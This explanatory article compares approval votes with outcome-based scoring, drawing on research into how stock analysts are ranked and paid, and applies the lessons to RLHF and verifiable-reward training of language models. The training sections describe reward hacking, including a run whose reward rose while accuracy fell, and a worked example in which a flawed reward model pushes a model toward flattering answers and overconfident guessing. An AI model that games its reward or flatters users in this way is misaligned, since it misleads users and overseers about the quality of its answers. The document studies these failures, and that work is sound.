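# Popularity votes versus outcome-based scoring as training signals for AI systems

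## Approval and outcomes as two ways of scoring advice

There are two common ways to score advice. An approval signal is based on what people say they prefer, such as a vote, a rating or a thumbs-up from those who received the advice. An outcome signal is based on checking the advice against a fact, such as a correct answer, a passed test or an event that later took place.

Banks, fund managers and financial publishers have ranked stock analysts by approval and by outcomes for decades, so there are unusually good records of what each method rewards. Developers now use the same two signals to rank and train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training changes the model so that it produces more of whatever scored well.

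Suppose a fund manager asks two advisers how likely a retailer's next quarterly earnings are to beat expectations. Ames puts the chance at 90% and Brandt at 40%. Ames phones every week, writes a clear note and gets the manager a meeting with the retailer's finance chief. Brandt sends a two-line email. In June the fund's staff vote on whose help they valued, and Ames gets 80 of the 100 points. In July the retailer reports earnings below expectations.

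A standard way to score the two forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $q$ and the result $a$, where $a$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = (q - a)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Ames gets $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$ and Brandt gets $(0.4 - 0)^2 = 0.16$, so Brandt scores better even though the voters preferred Ames. Had earnings beaten expectations, Ames would have scored 0.01 and Brandt 0.36, in agreement with the vote. A useful outcome score needs many questions, because even a perfectly judged 90% forecast fails one time in ten. The voters may still have chosen sensibly, since the meeting with the finance chief could have been worth more to them than either forecast.

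Over many questions, the Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the average score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Votes don't guarantee this property, because clients who like confident advisers can give the 100% forecast more points.

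### How fund managers pay for research

In real markets, Ames and Brandt would be sell-side analysts, who work at a brokerage or bank and publish earnings forecasts and stock recommendations for clients. The clients who matter most here are buy-side investors: mutual funds, hedge funds and other institutions that manage money. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide from the SEC, the US securities regulator, notes that brokerages usually charge nothing for their reports and recover the cost indirectly, through commissions on trades the research helps bring in.

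US law allows this arrangement. Section 28(e) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1975, protects money managers who pay more than the lowest available commission in order to get research, provided they decide in good faith that the commission is reasonable. The commission comes out of their clients' funds. In guidance on the rule, the SEC (2006) warned that managers therefore have a reason to trade too often, or to send orders to a broker who executes them badly, to earn research credits.

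European regulators tried to break this link through MiFID II, a set of EU rules that made investment firms pay for research separately from trading. Regulators in the UK and EU have since relaxed this requirement. *Investment research payment optionality for fund managers* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, lets fund managers combine the two payments again if they set research budgets and periodically assess the research they buy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2026/374* (2026), whose rules apply from June 6, 2026, gives EU firms the same choice and requires them to assess research quality every year, using criteria that include usability and contribution to better investment decisions. It seems a firm could base this assessment on either a record of forecast errors or a well-documented staff vote.

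When research has no price of its own, investment firms need some way to divide their commissions among brokers. Many use the traditional method, a broker vote, in which staff rate the brokers and analysts they deal with. S&P Global's *Breaking Down Broker Vote Fundamentals* (2023) gives the example of a firm that splits 1,000 points equally among ten investment staff, so that each has 100 to spread over ten research providers. Staff rate reports, financial models and corporate access (meetings with company executives that a broker arranges), which some firms weight more heavily than written research. The trading desk then directs business to brokers according to the result. S&P Global also warns that people who vote without a record of what they used tend to reward whatever happened most recently.

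These votes often take place before anyone can know whether the advice was right. Firms hold them quarterly, half-yearly or yearly. An analyst may forecast a company's annual earnings almost a year before the company announces them, so a client who votes every quarter can rate that analyst three times before the announcement. Recommendations are even harder to check, because analysts often say "buy" without giving a date by which the stock should have risen.

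Client votes also affect analysts' pay. *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 365 sell-side analysts, who ranked broker votes as the second most important factor in their compensation, after industry knowledge. *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) examined a major bank's actual pay records for 1988 to 2005 and found no evidence that more accurate earnings forecasts brought higher pay. The bank's 2005 evaluation booklet did not track forecast accuracy. Asked about the omission, the bank's research director replied that if clients "pay attention to and pay for the services of an analyst", then the analyst is a good one.

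The bank's managers told Groysberg and colleagues that votes measure an analyst's contribution better than trading volume does. A report that persuades a client to keep a stock produces no trade, but the client may then reward the bank with commissions on something else. Although the bank paid for approval, analysts could lose their jobs over very inaccurate forecasts. Those with unusually large errors were more likely to move to a lower-status bank or drop out of the main forecast database. A second high-status bank showed similar pay patterns, though the researchers doubted that their findings would hold at smaller brokerages.

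### How a score trains a language model

A language model writes text one piece at a time, picking each piece from a list of possibilities that each have a probability, so it can answer the same question in many different ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes some answers, a signal scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

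One popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with others to the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If one answer out of four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first answer gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the others. The calculation is the same whether the scores come from approval or from outcomes.

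Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores answers by approval. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, usually by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Finally, they train the language model to score highly with the reward model, which can rate far more answers than human raters could.

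To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same chance, because only the gap matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the reward model learns the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most likely. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, A ends up about one point ahead. The formula has no term for whether A is true, so if 73 raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one, the wrong answer scores about one point higher. Arena, a website where the public votes between AI models, uses the same formula to rate whole models.

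Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the goal of RLHF as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average score of the model's answers as high as possible.

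Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this goal and replaces the reward model with a check against a reference answer $y^*$:

$$R(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Outcome-based scoring of computer code often uses a set of tests that the program must pass. The score does not depend on a rater's taste, but the method needs something to check. An essay outline or a meal plan has no reference answer, and skill at checkable tasks does not automatically carry over to such work. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to reason before answering and scored the answers with a reward model. On tests of chat and creative writing, models that others had trained mainly on mathematics and similar reasoning problems averaged 10 to 25 points lower than theirs.

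A 0-or-1 reward is flawed even when answers can be checked, because it rewards lucky guesses. In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained on geometry problems a model that reads both images and text. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points with multiple-choice questions, compared with 12.0 points with open-ended ones. In the multiple-choice runs, the model often reached the correct option through wrong reasoning and still received full reward.

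The same 0-or-1 reward also makes guessing better than admitting ignorance. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. A model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, because honestly reporting its chance $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, has a perfect Brier score but earns 0.

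In experiments with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, was only slightly lower with the modified reward (62.1%) than with the plain one (63.0%). The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was much smaller, at 0.03 instead of 0.37. On kinds of questions absent from training, the gap was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after the plain reward and 0.21 after the modified one. Both rewards are outcome signals, but they had quite different effects on how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

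### Why training puts more pressure on a signal

Developers can use either signal to evaluate a finished model or to train one, and many now combine the two in training. In an evaluation, the score cannot change the model's answers, so if the signal overrates some kind of answer, the result shifts by roughly the size of the error times how often such answers appear. Training on that signal makes the overrated answers more common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a system trained with a reward model may behave worse than the reward model's fit to human comparisons would suggest.

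Developers try to limit the damage with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives two reasons for the penalty: preserving the model's command of language and preventing reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to the penalized problem:

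$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\tau}$$

The fully trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

An invented example shows what this does to a small flaw. Suppose 1% of a model's answers open with flattery, the reward model overrates those answers by 2 points, and all other answers score the same. In an evaluation, the flaw raises the model's average score by 0.02 points, which hardly anyone would notice. After full training, flattering answers make up about 36% of the total with $\tau = 0.5$, and 97% with a weaker penalty of $\tau = 0.25$. Real training runs usually stop well short of this solution, but they move toward it.

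Outcome signals can have the same problem wherever a check has a gap. Verma (2026) mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models against programmed checks.

Human analysts face a milder version of this pressure. They can learn over a career what clients vote for, but they cannot write thousands of versions of a note and keep the ones clients like. At the bank Groysberg and colleagues studied, analysts averaged 140 one-on-one meetings with buy-side clients in 2005.

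## What fund managers vote for in the Institutional Investor poll

The best-known vote on stock analysts is the All-America Research Team, a poll that the trade magazine *Institutional Investor* has run every year since 1972. Unlike an investment firm's private broker vote, the poll is public and covers the whole industry. The magazine, as quoted by Groysberg and colleagues, asks fund managers and buy-side analysts to name the sell-side analysts who were "most helpful to them and their institution" over the past twelve months. Each October it publishes the top three analysts and runners-up in every sector. The polling business is now called Extel.

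### How the poll turns votes into a ranking

*How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* (Jung, Lu and Wu, 2019) describes how the polls of 2001 to 2014 worked. Voting opened about five months before publication and lasted four weeks. Brokerages could send Institutional Investor lists of their clients, but the magazine decided who qualified. Voters had to actively manage money for institutional clients at firms above an undisclosed minimum size. The 2018 poll drew 3,900 investment professionals, just under a third of them at hedge funds, according to the magazine's *Hedge Funds Disdain (Most) Sell-Side Analysts. Here's Who They Actually Like*.

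Votes from firms that manage more money count for more. A first-place vote from a firm in the largest size class earns an analyst 24 points, while a fourth-place vote from a firm in the smallest class earns 1. A firm can't gain influence by sending in more ballots. If two people at one of the largest firms both put the same chemicals analyst first, each ballot earns the analyst 12 points. First place requires at least 15 votes, and the other top places require at least 10. Runners-up must also score within 35% of the third-placed analyst.

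This weighting makes sense as a measure of an analyst's commercial value, since the biggest funds tend to pay the most commission. It would be an odd way to judge accuracy, because a bad earnings forecast is equally wrong for small and large funds. Most companies have reported their previous year's earnings by the time voting opens, so voters could check last year's forecasts, but the procedure doesn't require them to.

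The magazine also asks clients which qualities they value in an analyst. They rank industry knowledge and integrity near the top of twelve criteria, and stock selection and accurate earnings estimates near the bottom. Voters regularly mention accessibility, access to company management and special services. These reasons are self-reported, and a fund manager may not know exactly why one analyst came to mind before another.

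The publisher has a commercial interest in the ranking too. In 1995 it began selling banks detailed counts of the votes analysts received. *The Role of Third-Party Rankings in Status Dynamics*, which uses this poll as its test case, argues that an audience may lose interest in a ranking that hardly changes from year to year, which gives the publisher a reason to alter how the ranking works.

### What votes are worth to an analyst

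Analysts who do well in the poll earn much more than those who don't. In their study of a major bank's pay records, Groysberg and colleagues counted an analyst as a star if the magazine named them in the top three or as a runner-up. For 1994 to 2005 they had 401 yearly pay figures with which to fit an equation of the form

$$\ln(\text{pay}) = a + b \times \text{star} + \text{other factors}$$

Here "star" is 1 for a star analyst and 0 for any other analyst. The other factors included forecast accuracy, experience, the total market value of the companies an analyst covered, and the fees the bank earned by selling new shares for those companies. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of pay, stars earn a fraction $e^b - 1$ more than analysts who are similar on these factors. The estimate of $b$ was 0.476, so stars earned 61% more than similar analysts.

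Some of this gap probably reflects ability, since an analyst who is good at the job in ways the data don't capture may win both votes and bonuses. The researchers also compared each analyst's pay in star years with the same person's pay in other years, which removes any lasting difference in ability between people. In this comparison, gaining star status was associated with a 16% rise in pay, and losing it with a similar fall. The 16% figure may be too low for established stars, because an analyst who never loses the title has no other years to compare. Analysts who were stars throughout their time at the bank earned 109% more than those who never were.

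Votes seem to matter more for an analyst's pay than the star title does. For 1996 to 2002, Groysberg and colleagues had each analyst's vote count, including those of analysts who missed the published list. Going from no votes to at least five without making the list was associated with 46% higher pay, and going from no votes to star status was associated with 63% higher pay. One to four votes made no clear difference. After controlling for the number of votes, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the title.

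The likely reason is that poll votes closely track broker votes, which bring in revenue. Of the ten analysts with the most client votes at the bank in 2005, eight were stars in the poll, compared with none of the ten with the fewest. Before May 1975, fixed US commissions of 20 to 30 cents a share covered the cost of brokers' analysts, according to CFA Institute's review of a book by Groysberg and Healy. That arrangement stopped working once rates fell, so a broker now has more reason to care which analysts its clients will reward. One analyst told Brown and colleagues that broker votes determined how the employer allocated 25% of its bonus pool.

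For the bank, a vote is a business result. Groysberg and colleagues classify star ratings as an "outcome-based" measure of performance because they reflect revenue. A bank that bases analysts' pay on votes may therefore be measuring what it wants to measure. As a signal about the advice, however, the vote measures only approval, because no one has checked whether the advice was right.

The researchers looked for a link between accuracy and pay using five measures of forecast error, each with both annual and quarterly forecasts, across all 18 years of pay records. They also removed most of the other factors in case these were hiding an effect. In the largest of the ten estimates, analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation better had pay about 0.03 standard deviations higher, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The bank's analysts differed in accuracy about as much as analysts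 elsewhere, so the bank had not just hired people who all forecast equally well.

Accuracy still mattered at the bottom of the range, where analysts could lose their jobs over very large errors. Groysberg and colleagues compare this to a Mirrlees contract, in which pay stays the same across normal results but very bad results bring a severe penalty. Analysts gain nothing directly by improving from average to excellent forecasts. The records don't show who was fired, so some of the inaccurate analysts who left may have done so by choice.

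Good stock picks raised analysts' pay slightly more than accurate forecasts did, mostly through publicity. *The Wall Street Journal* published a yearly list of the analysts whose recommendations had made the most money, and analysts on the list were paid about 16% more. By the bank's own measure of stock-picking, the 30% return typical of a listed analyst added only about 2% to pay.

Analysts elsewhere describe their pay in similar terms. Brown and colleagues asked them to rate nine factors from 0 to 6 and counted a 5 or 6 as "very important".

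| Factor | Share of analysts who called it very important to their pay |
|---|---|
| Industry knowledge | 72% |
| Standing in analyst rankings or broker votes | 67% |
| Professional integrity | 64% |
| Accessibility and responsiveness | 64% |
| Relationship with management of covered companies | 45% |
| Generating underwriting business or trading commissions | 44% |
| Written reports | 39% |
| Profitable stock recommendations | 35% |
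| Accurate and timely earnings forecasts | 24% |

Of the analysts who responded, 83% said broker or client votes were very important for career advancement, compared with 37% for the *Institutional Investor* poll and 15% for *The Wall Street Journal*'s ranking. Only about 11% of the analysts who received the survey completed it, and some may have overstated the importance of flattering qualities such as integrity. Vanity is less likely to explain why they ranked accurate forecasts last, and the bank's pay records are consistent with that ranking.

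### Access and service

Hedge fund managers who spoke to Institutional Investor in 2018 said that sell-side firms help them most by arranging corporate access. One explained that at a broker's conference "we can meet 10 managements in two days", which would be hard to do otherwise.

Analysts can offer this service because they talk to executives often. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, 53% of analysts said they had direct contact at least five times a year with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company they covered. Analysts rated private phone calls the most useful kind of contact. One analyst said money managers pay much closer attention when an analyst mentions having just spent 20 or 30 minutes with senior management.

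Regulation FD, a US rule from 2000, bars companies from giving important information to selected investors or analysts before making it public. Analysts therefore listen for context and tone. One told the researchers that a past or current employer had brought in an FBI profiler for four hours to teach staff to tell when executives were lying or uncomfortable.

Maber, Groysberg and Healy (2021), in *An Empirical Examination of Sell-Side Brokerage Analysts’ Published Research, Concierge Services*, used one broker's internal records to measure how analysts build relationships with clients. They found that personal phone calls to clients and non-deal road shows, both overlooked by earlier research, were important. On a non-deal road show, an analyst takes a company's executives to meet investors without trying to sell them new shares.

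The broker kept a points score for some of these services. An analyst earned 9 points for each day of a road show, 12 for a field trip, and 3 for each meeting with executives or each company presenting at a conference. The points did not depend on whether the analyst's forecasts were right. Maber and colleagues suggest that analysts may face a trade-off between producing accurate earnings research and doing well on measures of client relationships. One plausible reason is that an analyst who spends three days taking executives around Boston has three fewer days to work on a financial model. The evidence comes from a single broker, so the size of any trade-off could be quite different elsewhere.

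Clients seem to value access more when it is scarce. Green, Jame and colleagues (2011) studied how research and special services affect a broker's share of trading in a company's stock. The effects were stronger for companies that few analysts covered and that attended few investor conferences, as one would expect if clients are paying for information and contacts they can't easily get elsewhere.

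Companies control this access and can withdraw it. One analyst told Brown and colleagues that a company's management immediately cancelled a scheduled road show after the analyst lowered their recommendation on its stock. Another pointed out that a company with a sell rating is unlikely to attend the analyst's conference, which makes the conference less attractive to clients and costs the broker revenue.

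Clients may also respect an analyst for publishing bad news. Brown and colleagues asked analysts what would happen if they issued an earnings forecast well below those of other analysts. 21% thought it very likely that clients would find them more credible, and about 16% thought it very likely that they would lose access to management. They considered a loss of access more likely after an unusually negative stock recommendation than after a low forecast. A vote that rewards both independence and access can therefore give analysts conflicting incentives. *Sell-side analysts as social intermediaries* (Li, 2024) describes how analysts carefully maintain social ties with both clients and management.

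### Knowledge and persuasion

Industry knowledge comes first in both the poll's criteria and the analysts' survey, but it is much harder to check than a forecast. Clients mostly judge it from conversations and written reports, so an analyst's skill at explaining also influences their judgment.

The University of Warwick's *When it comes to analysts, forecasting is a red herring* (2016) describes Shahed Imam and Crawford Spence's interviews with 49 buy-side and sell-side analysts. Imam and Spence wanted to know why investors use analysts' work when its forecasts are known for bias. They concluded that clients mainly want context, such as how a business works and what assumptions lie behind a forecast. Imam said analysts succeed more through how they present this information than through their recommendations.

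One interviewee liked sell-side analysts who "help me to understand the businesses" but did not believe anything they said about share prices. Spence compared the ideal analyst to a weather forecaster who can explain how different events interact without saying exactly where it will rain tomorrow. Interviewees also said that consistently inaccurate forecasts would damage an analyst's reputation, which fits the pattern of dismissals at the bank.

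Presentation can be a real part of the service. Suppose an analyst explains that a retailer's profits depend mainly on how much unsold clothing it has to discount. A fund manager who understands this can update the profit forecast when new inventory figures come out, even if the analyst's forecast was wrong. But an analyst could give an equally clear explanation when the retailer's real problem is rising rent. Either explanation might win the fund manager's vote, unless the manager knows enough to recognize the wrong one.

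*Beauty premium?* tested whether the looks of 1,135 US analysts affected their chances of becoming stars, after accounting for their performance. On average, they did not, but better-looking analysts had an advantage in sectors where fund managers knew much less than the analysts did about how well the analysts were performing. Good-looking women were less likely to become stars. It seems that voters can mostly ignore irrelevant qualities when they have good information about performance, but are more easily swayed when they don't.

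### What winning does to an analyst's forecasts

Stars already differ from other analysts, so comparing the two groups can't show the effect of the star title itself. Jung and colleagues therefore studied analysts who narrowly won or missed it. They counted only the top three as stars, a stricter definition than the one in the pay study, and compared each third-placed analyst with the first runner-up in the same sector.

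These pairs had similar support. Third-placed analysts scored 11.8 points on average, and the average gap to the runner-up was about 1.6 points. Analysts don't know their own score or the score they need before the results come out, so they can't work just hard enough to place third. Among close pairs, the errors, boldness and frequency of analysts' earlier forecasts did not predict who would win.

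The method is called a regression-discontinuity design. Let $z$ be an analyst's score minus the rival's score, and let $y$ be some feature of the analyst's later forecasts, such as how optimistic they are. The effect of winning is

$$d = \lim_{z \to 0^+} E[y \mid z] \;-\; \lim_{z \to 0^-} E[y \mid z]$$

The first term is the average for analysts who barely won, and the second is for those who barely lost. Few pairs are nearly tied, so the researchers fitted a trend on each side of zero and measured the gap between the two trends at zero. They repeated the calculation with all pairs and with only the closest ones. They compared the forecasts of analysts covering the same company in the same year.

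Winners became more optimistic. In the researchers' preferred range of close pairs, third-placed analysts forecast earnings about 17 cents a share higher than the runners-up did, relative to what companies later reported. The gap was about 9 cents across all pairs. Winners also moved further from other analysts' forecasts. They ranked about 24 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the analyst furthest from the average forecast for a company.

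The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Winners' forecasts missed by about 11 cents a share more among close pairs, but there was no clear difference across all pairs. A few very large misses may also have strongly affected this estimate, since third-placed analysts' forecasts missed by 52 cents on average but by a median of only 12 cents.

*Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the research. Winners were again more optimistic, this time in their stock recommendations as well as their forecasts. Share prices reacted more strongly when winners revised a forecast, companies gave them higher priority on earnings calls, and they had better careers afterwards. The abstract does not mention a loss of accuracy, so the finding on optimism is safer to rely on.

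The researchers think winners use their new influence to bring in trading commissions. Optimism helps because any investor can buy a stock an analyst likes, while investors are more limited in how much they can sell of one the analyst dislikes. Analysts who haven't yet won have to worry that too much optimism will damage their growing reputations, but winners can risk more damage. An immediate pay rise is a less obvious explanation, at least at the bank Groysberg and colleagues studied, where third-placed analysts and runners-up earned similar amounts.

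Most winners did not do worse in the next vote. About 56% of third-placed analysts finished in the top three a year later, compared with 37% of first runners-up. These figures don't show that the title helped, because the researchers did not apply the same careful comparison to the following year's votes.

Voters may judge stars more leniently than unranked analysts. Klement, in the newsletter *Klement on Investing*, summarises a paper by Gil Aharoni and colleagues on how analysts win and keep the title. Voters reward good calls from any analyst and punish unranked analysts for blunders, but they tend to overlook a star's blunders. Klement suggests this is because clients want to hear riskier ideas too, and a star who feared losing the title over one mistake might share only the safest ones. This leniency gives stars a reason to make bold forecasts, which fits what Jung and colleagues found.

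### Why the votes may still be sensible

Fund managers could have good reasons to rank forecasts near the bottom. Large funds employ their own analysts, and several hedge fund managers told Institutional Investor that they rely on those in-house analysts to find investment ideas. "We don't use them for idea generation", one said of the sell side. A fund can also average the published forecasts for a company, so one analyst's slightly better number may add little. A meeting with the finance chief or a long conversation about the industry is harder to replace. If so, the poll measures the value of a service in which forecasts play a fairly small part.

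Voters also seem to notice results when they matter. Besides the research Klement describes, Institutional Investor reports that younger, unranked analysts tend to get voted in after a year of good stock picks, and cites a study in which stars' recommendations did better than their unranked peers'. Birru and Gokkaya studied "top picks", the stocks analysts single out as their best ideas. Institutional investors could tell good top picks from bad ones, and analysts who made bad ones suffered for it. An approval signal can therefore contain a good deal of information about outcomes if voters can check them.

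This defence works best for the professionals who vote. Birru and Gokkaya found that retail investors, who buy shares for themselves, could not tell good top picks from bad ones. A retail investor who sees that an analyst made the All-America team might reasonably assume the title is awarded for forecasting. Even the professionals are often spending their clients' money, and those clients don't get to meet the finance chief.

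MiFID II changed this incentive in Europe from 2018. Managers had to pay for research themselves or charge their clients through a research budget, which gave them more reason to ask what each service was worth. They could still use votes to divide the budget, so analysts had a reason to please them. The UK and EU now allow managers to pay for research and trading together again, so European managers can reward a popular analyst through the commissions on their clients' trades.

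## Ranking analysts by results at StarMine and The Wall Street Journal

Analysts publish their forecasts and recommendations, so anyone with the data can rank them without polling clients. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing such a ranking in 1993, and StarMine, a financial data company, followed in 1998.

Refinitiv (2021), which owned StarMine at the time, quotes the StarMine founder's story of looking up earnings forecasts for the computer maker Dell. The highest was $4.14 a share, the lowest was $1.98, and the average was about $3.00. Investors call this average the consensus, even though these forecasts differed widely. The founder thought a better average would give more weight to analysts who had been accurate before, which required a record of each analyst's accuracy.

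### How StarMine scored forecasts and stock picks

StarMine's "Top Earnings Estimators" list named three analysts in each industry. For each company, StarMine compares an analyst's forecast with the company's reported earnings, then compares the error with other analysts' errors. It adjusts for how much analysts' errors varied and for the size of the company's earnings. It repeats the calculation daily, then combines the results into scores for each company, each industry and the analyst's work overall. According to the South China Morning Post's *StarMine awards rank analysts against their peers*, the score for a single company runs from 0 to 100, and an average analyst gets 50. The exact formula is proprietary.

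Comparing analysts with their rivals matters because some companies are much harder to forecast than others. An airline analyst who misses by 20 cents when rivals miss by 50 has done better than a utility analyst who misses by 5 cents when rivals miss by 3. Daily scoring also rewards being early. If one analyst raises a forecast in March and everyone else catches up in June, the first analyst scores better for three months. Copying the consensus earns a score near 50. Thomson Reuters (2014), an earlier owner of StarMine, credited the winners with estimates that were timely and different from the consensus.

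The "Top Stock Pickers" list ranked analysts on their stock recommendations, not their earnings forecasts. For the 2007 awards, according to the South China Morning Post, StarMine built an imaginary portfolio from each analyst's recommendations, without borrowed money, and compared it with all the stocks in the industry, weighted by market value. StarMine rebalanced the portfolio every month and whenever the analyst changed a rating or added or dropped a company.

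Suppose airline stocks as a group gain 10% in a year, while a stock that an analyst rated "buy" gains 18% and one the analyst rated "sell" gains 4%. The analyst earns credit for about 8 points of extra return on the "buy" and about 6 on the "sell", even though the "sell" stock rose. Fidelity's *LSEG StarMine*, which explains a related score for whole research firms, adds that a "hold" scores well when the stock performs in line with its industry.

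An analyst who happens to cover an industry's best companies can beat the industry benchmark by rating them all a "buy". According to Mondo Visione, StarMine's early method used a benchmark built from each analyst's own list of companies, so rating all of them a "buy" would gain nothing. The later method kept a version of this test as an entry requirement, so winners had to earn at least three stars on a rating relative to their own coverage as well as beat the industry benchmark.

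### How The Wall Street Journal scored stock picks

The Journal's list, "Best on the Street", named five analysts in each industry from 2003 to 2011 and three in 2012 and 2013. In 2012 it had 132 winners in 44 industries, chosen from more than 2,000 analysts, according to FactSet (2012), which supplied the data.

The Journal added up the one-day returns on an analyst's recommendations over a year. Each return ran from the day before the analyst published the recommendation to the close of trading on publication day. This method rewards analysts whose recommendations appear on days when prices jump, whether or not the recommendations caused the jumps.

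Suppose a retailer's stock closes at $100 on Monday. On Tuesday morning the company reports strong sales, and the stock opens at $110. An analyst upgrades it to "buy" at 11 a.m., and it closes at $111. The analyst gets credit for an 11% return, while a client who read the upgrade and bought at $110 made less than 1%. A rival who recommended the stock the previous Friday gets credit only for Friday's price change, although the rival's clients gained the most. StarMine's imaginary portfolio would have held the stock since Friday and included Tuesday's jump.

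FactSet describes the 2012 score more broadly, saying it used each eligible stock's estimated total return, including dividends, and the number of stocks an analyst covered. The Journal may therefore have changed some details of the scoring over the years.

Analysts were eligible only if they covered at least five qualifying stocks in an industry, normally including two of its ten largest, according to a summary by HKUST, a university in Hong Kong. In 2001, only 1,370 of more than 4,000 analysts met the requirements. Small and medium-sized brokerages tend to cover smaller companies, so many of their analysts could not win however good their picks were.

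The results-based lists had few analysts in common with the poll. In one dataset, the poll named an average of 191 analysts a year from 2003 to 2013, and only 13% of them also made StarMine's stock-picking list in the same year. The Journal's list overlapped with the poll even less. HKUST likens the poll to a club and the Journal's list to a tournament. The Journal's list changed more from year to year, and 15% of all analysts in the data made it at least once, compared with 7% for the poll.

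### Which rankings still exist

Of the four lists, only the poll is clearly still running. Bank of America's *BofA Global Research Awards Information* (2026) reports that 4,430 people at 1,705 firms took part in the All-America edition of October 2025. Extel now weights their votes by how much each firm pays in US trading commissions, which ties the poll more closely to brokers' revenue.

The last known Journal list dates from April 2013. StarMine's analyst awards continued until at least March 2021, when Refinitiv wrote that StarMine still gave them in many countries. The investment bank Stifel (2020) had announced its winners the previous September. There is no clear sign of a later edition. Capital Economics received a 2023 award under the StarMine name, but it was for predicting stock indices in Reuters polls. Bank of America's 2026 list of its research awards mentions only Extel polls,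 which is weak evidence that StarMine's analyst awards have ended.

StarMine's accuracy scores remain in use as a data product. LSEG, StarMine's current owner, sells "SmartEstimates", which give more weight to recent forecasts and to analysts with good records, much as the founder wanted to do for Dell.

### How the winners performed afterwards

A client choosing an analyst wants to know who will do well next year, but all of these lists are based on past years. In *The origin of outperformance for stock recommendations by sell-side analysts*, Kucheev and Sorensson (2016) cite an earlier comparison they made with a colleague. It covered the poll, the Journal's list and both StarMine lists from 2003 to 2013, and followed the winners' recommendations into 2014. The data included 172,525 recommendation changes on 6,443 companies.

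For each group of analysts, the researchers put an imaginary dollar into every new "buy" at the close of trading on the day it came out. They kept the stock for a year unless the analyst changed the recommendation first. They did the same for every new "sell" in a separate portfolio, and subtracted the return on the "sells" from the return on the "buys". To remove gains that any investor could have made by holding certain types of stock, they fitted the equation

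$$R_p - R_f = \alpha + \beta_1 (R_m - R_f) + \beta_2\,\text{SMB} + \beta_3\,\text{HML} + \beta_4\,\text{UMD} + \varepsilon$$

$R_p$ is the portfolio's return, $R_f$ is the return on a riskless investment and $R_m$ is the return on the whole market. SMB is the gap in returns between small and large companies, HML is the gap between stocks that are cheap relative to their accounting value and those that are expensive, and UMD is the gap between stocks that have recently risen and those that have fallen. The remainder, $\alpha$, is the excess return.

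| List | What it scored | Excess return per month in the year after winning | Change from the year before the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarMine earnings estimators | Accuracy and timing of forecasts | 0.97% | No clear change |
| Journal | One-day returns | 0.63% | −1.48 points |
| StarMine stock pickers | Returns on an imaginary portfolio | 0.54% | −1.37 points |
| Poll | Clients' votes | 0.14% | −0.26 points |

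Analysts who were on none of the lists earned 0.47%. The earnings estimators did significantly better than the stock pickers, the poll's stars and the unlisted analysts. Their lead over the Journal's stars was not statistically significant. The poll's stars did significantly worse than the unlisted analysts.

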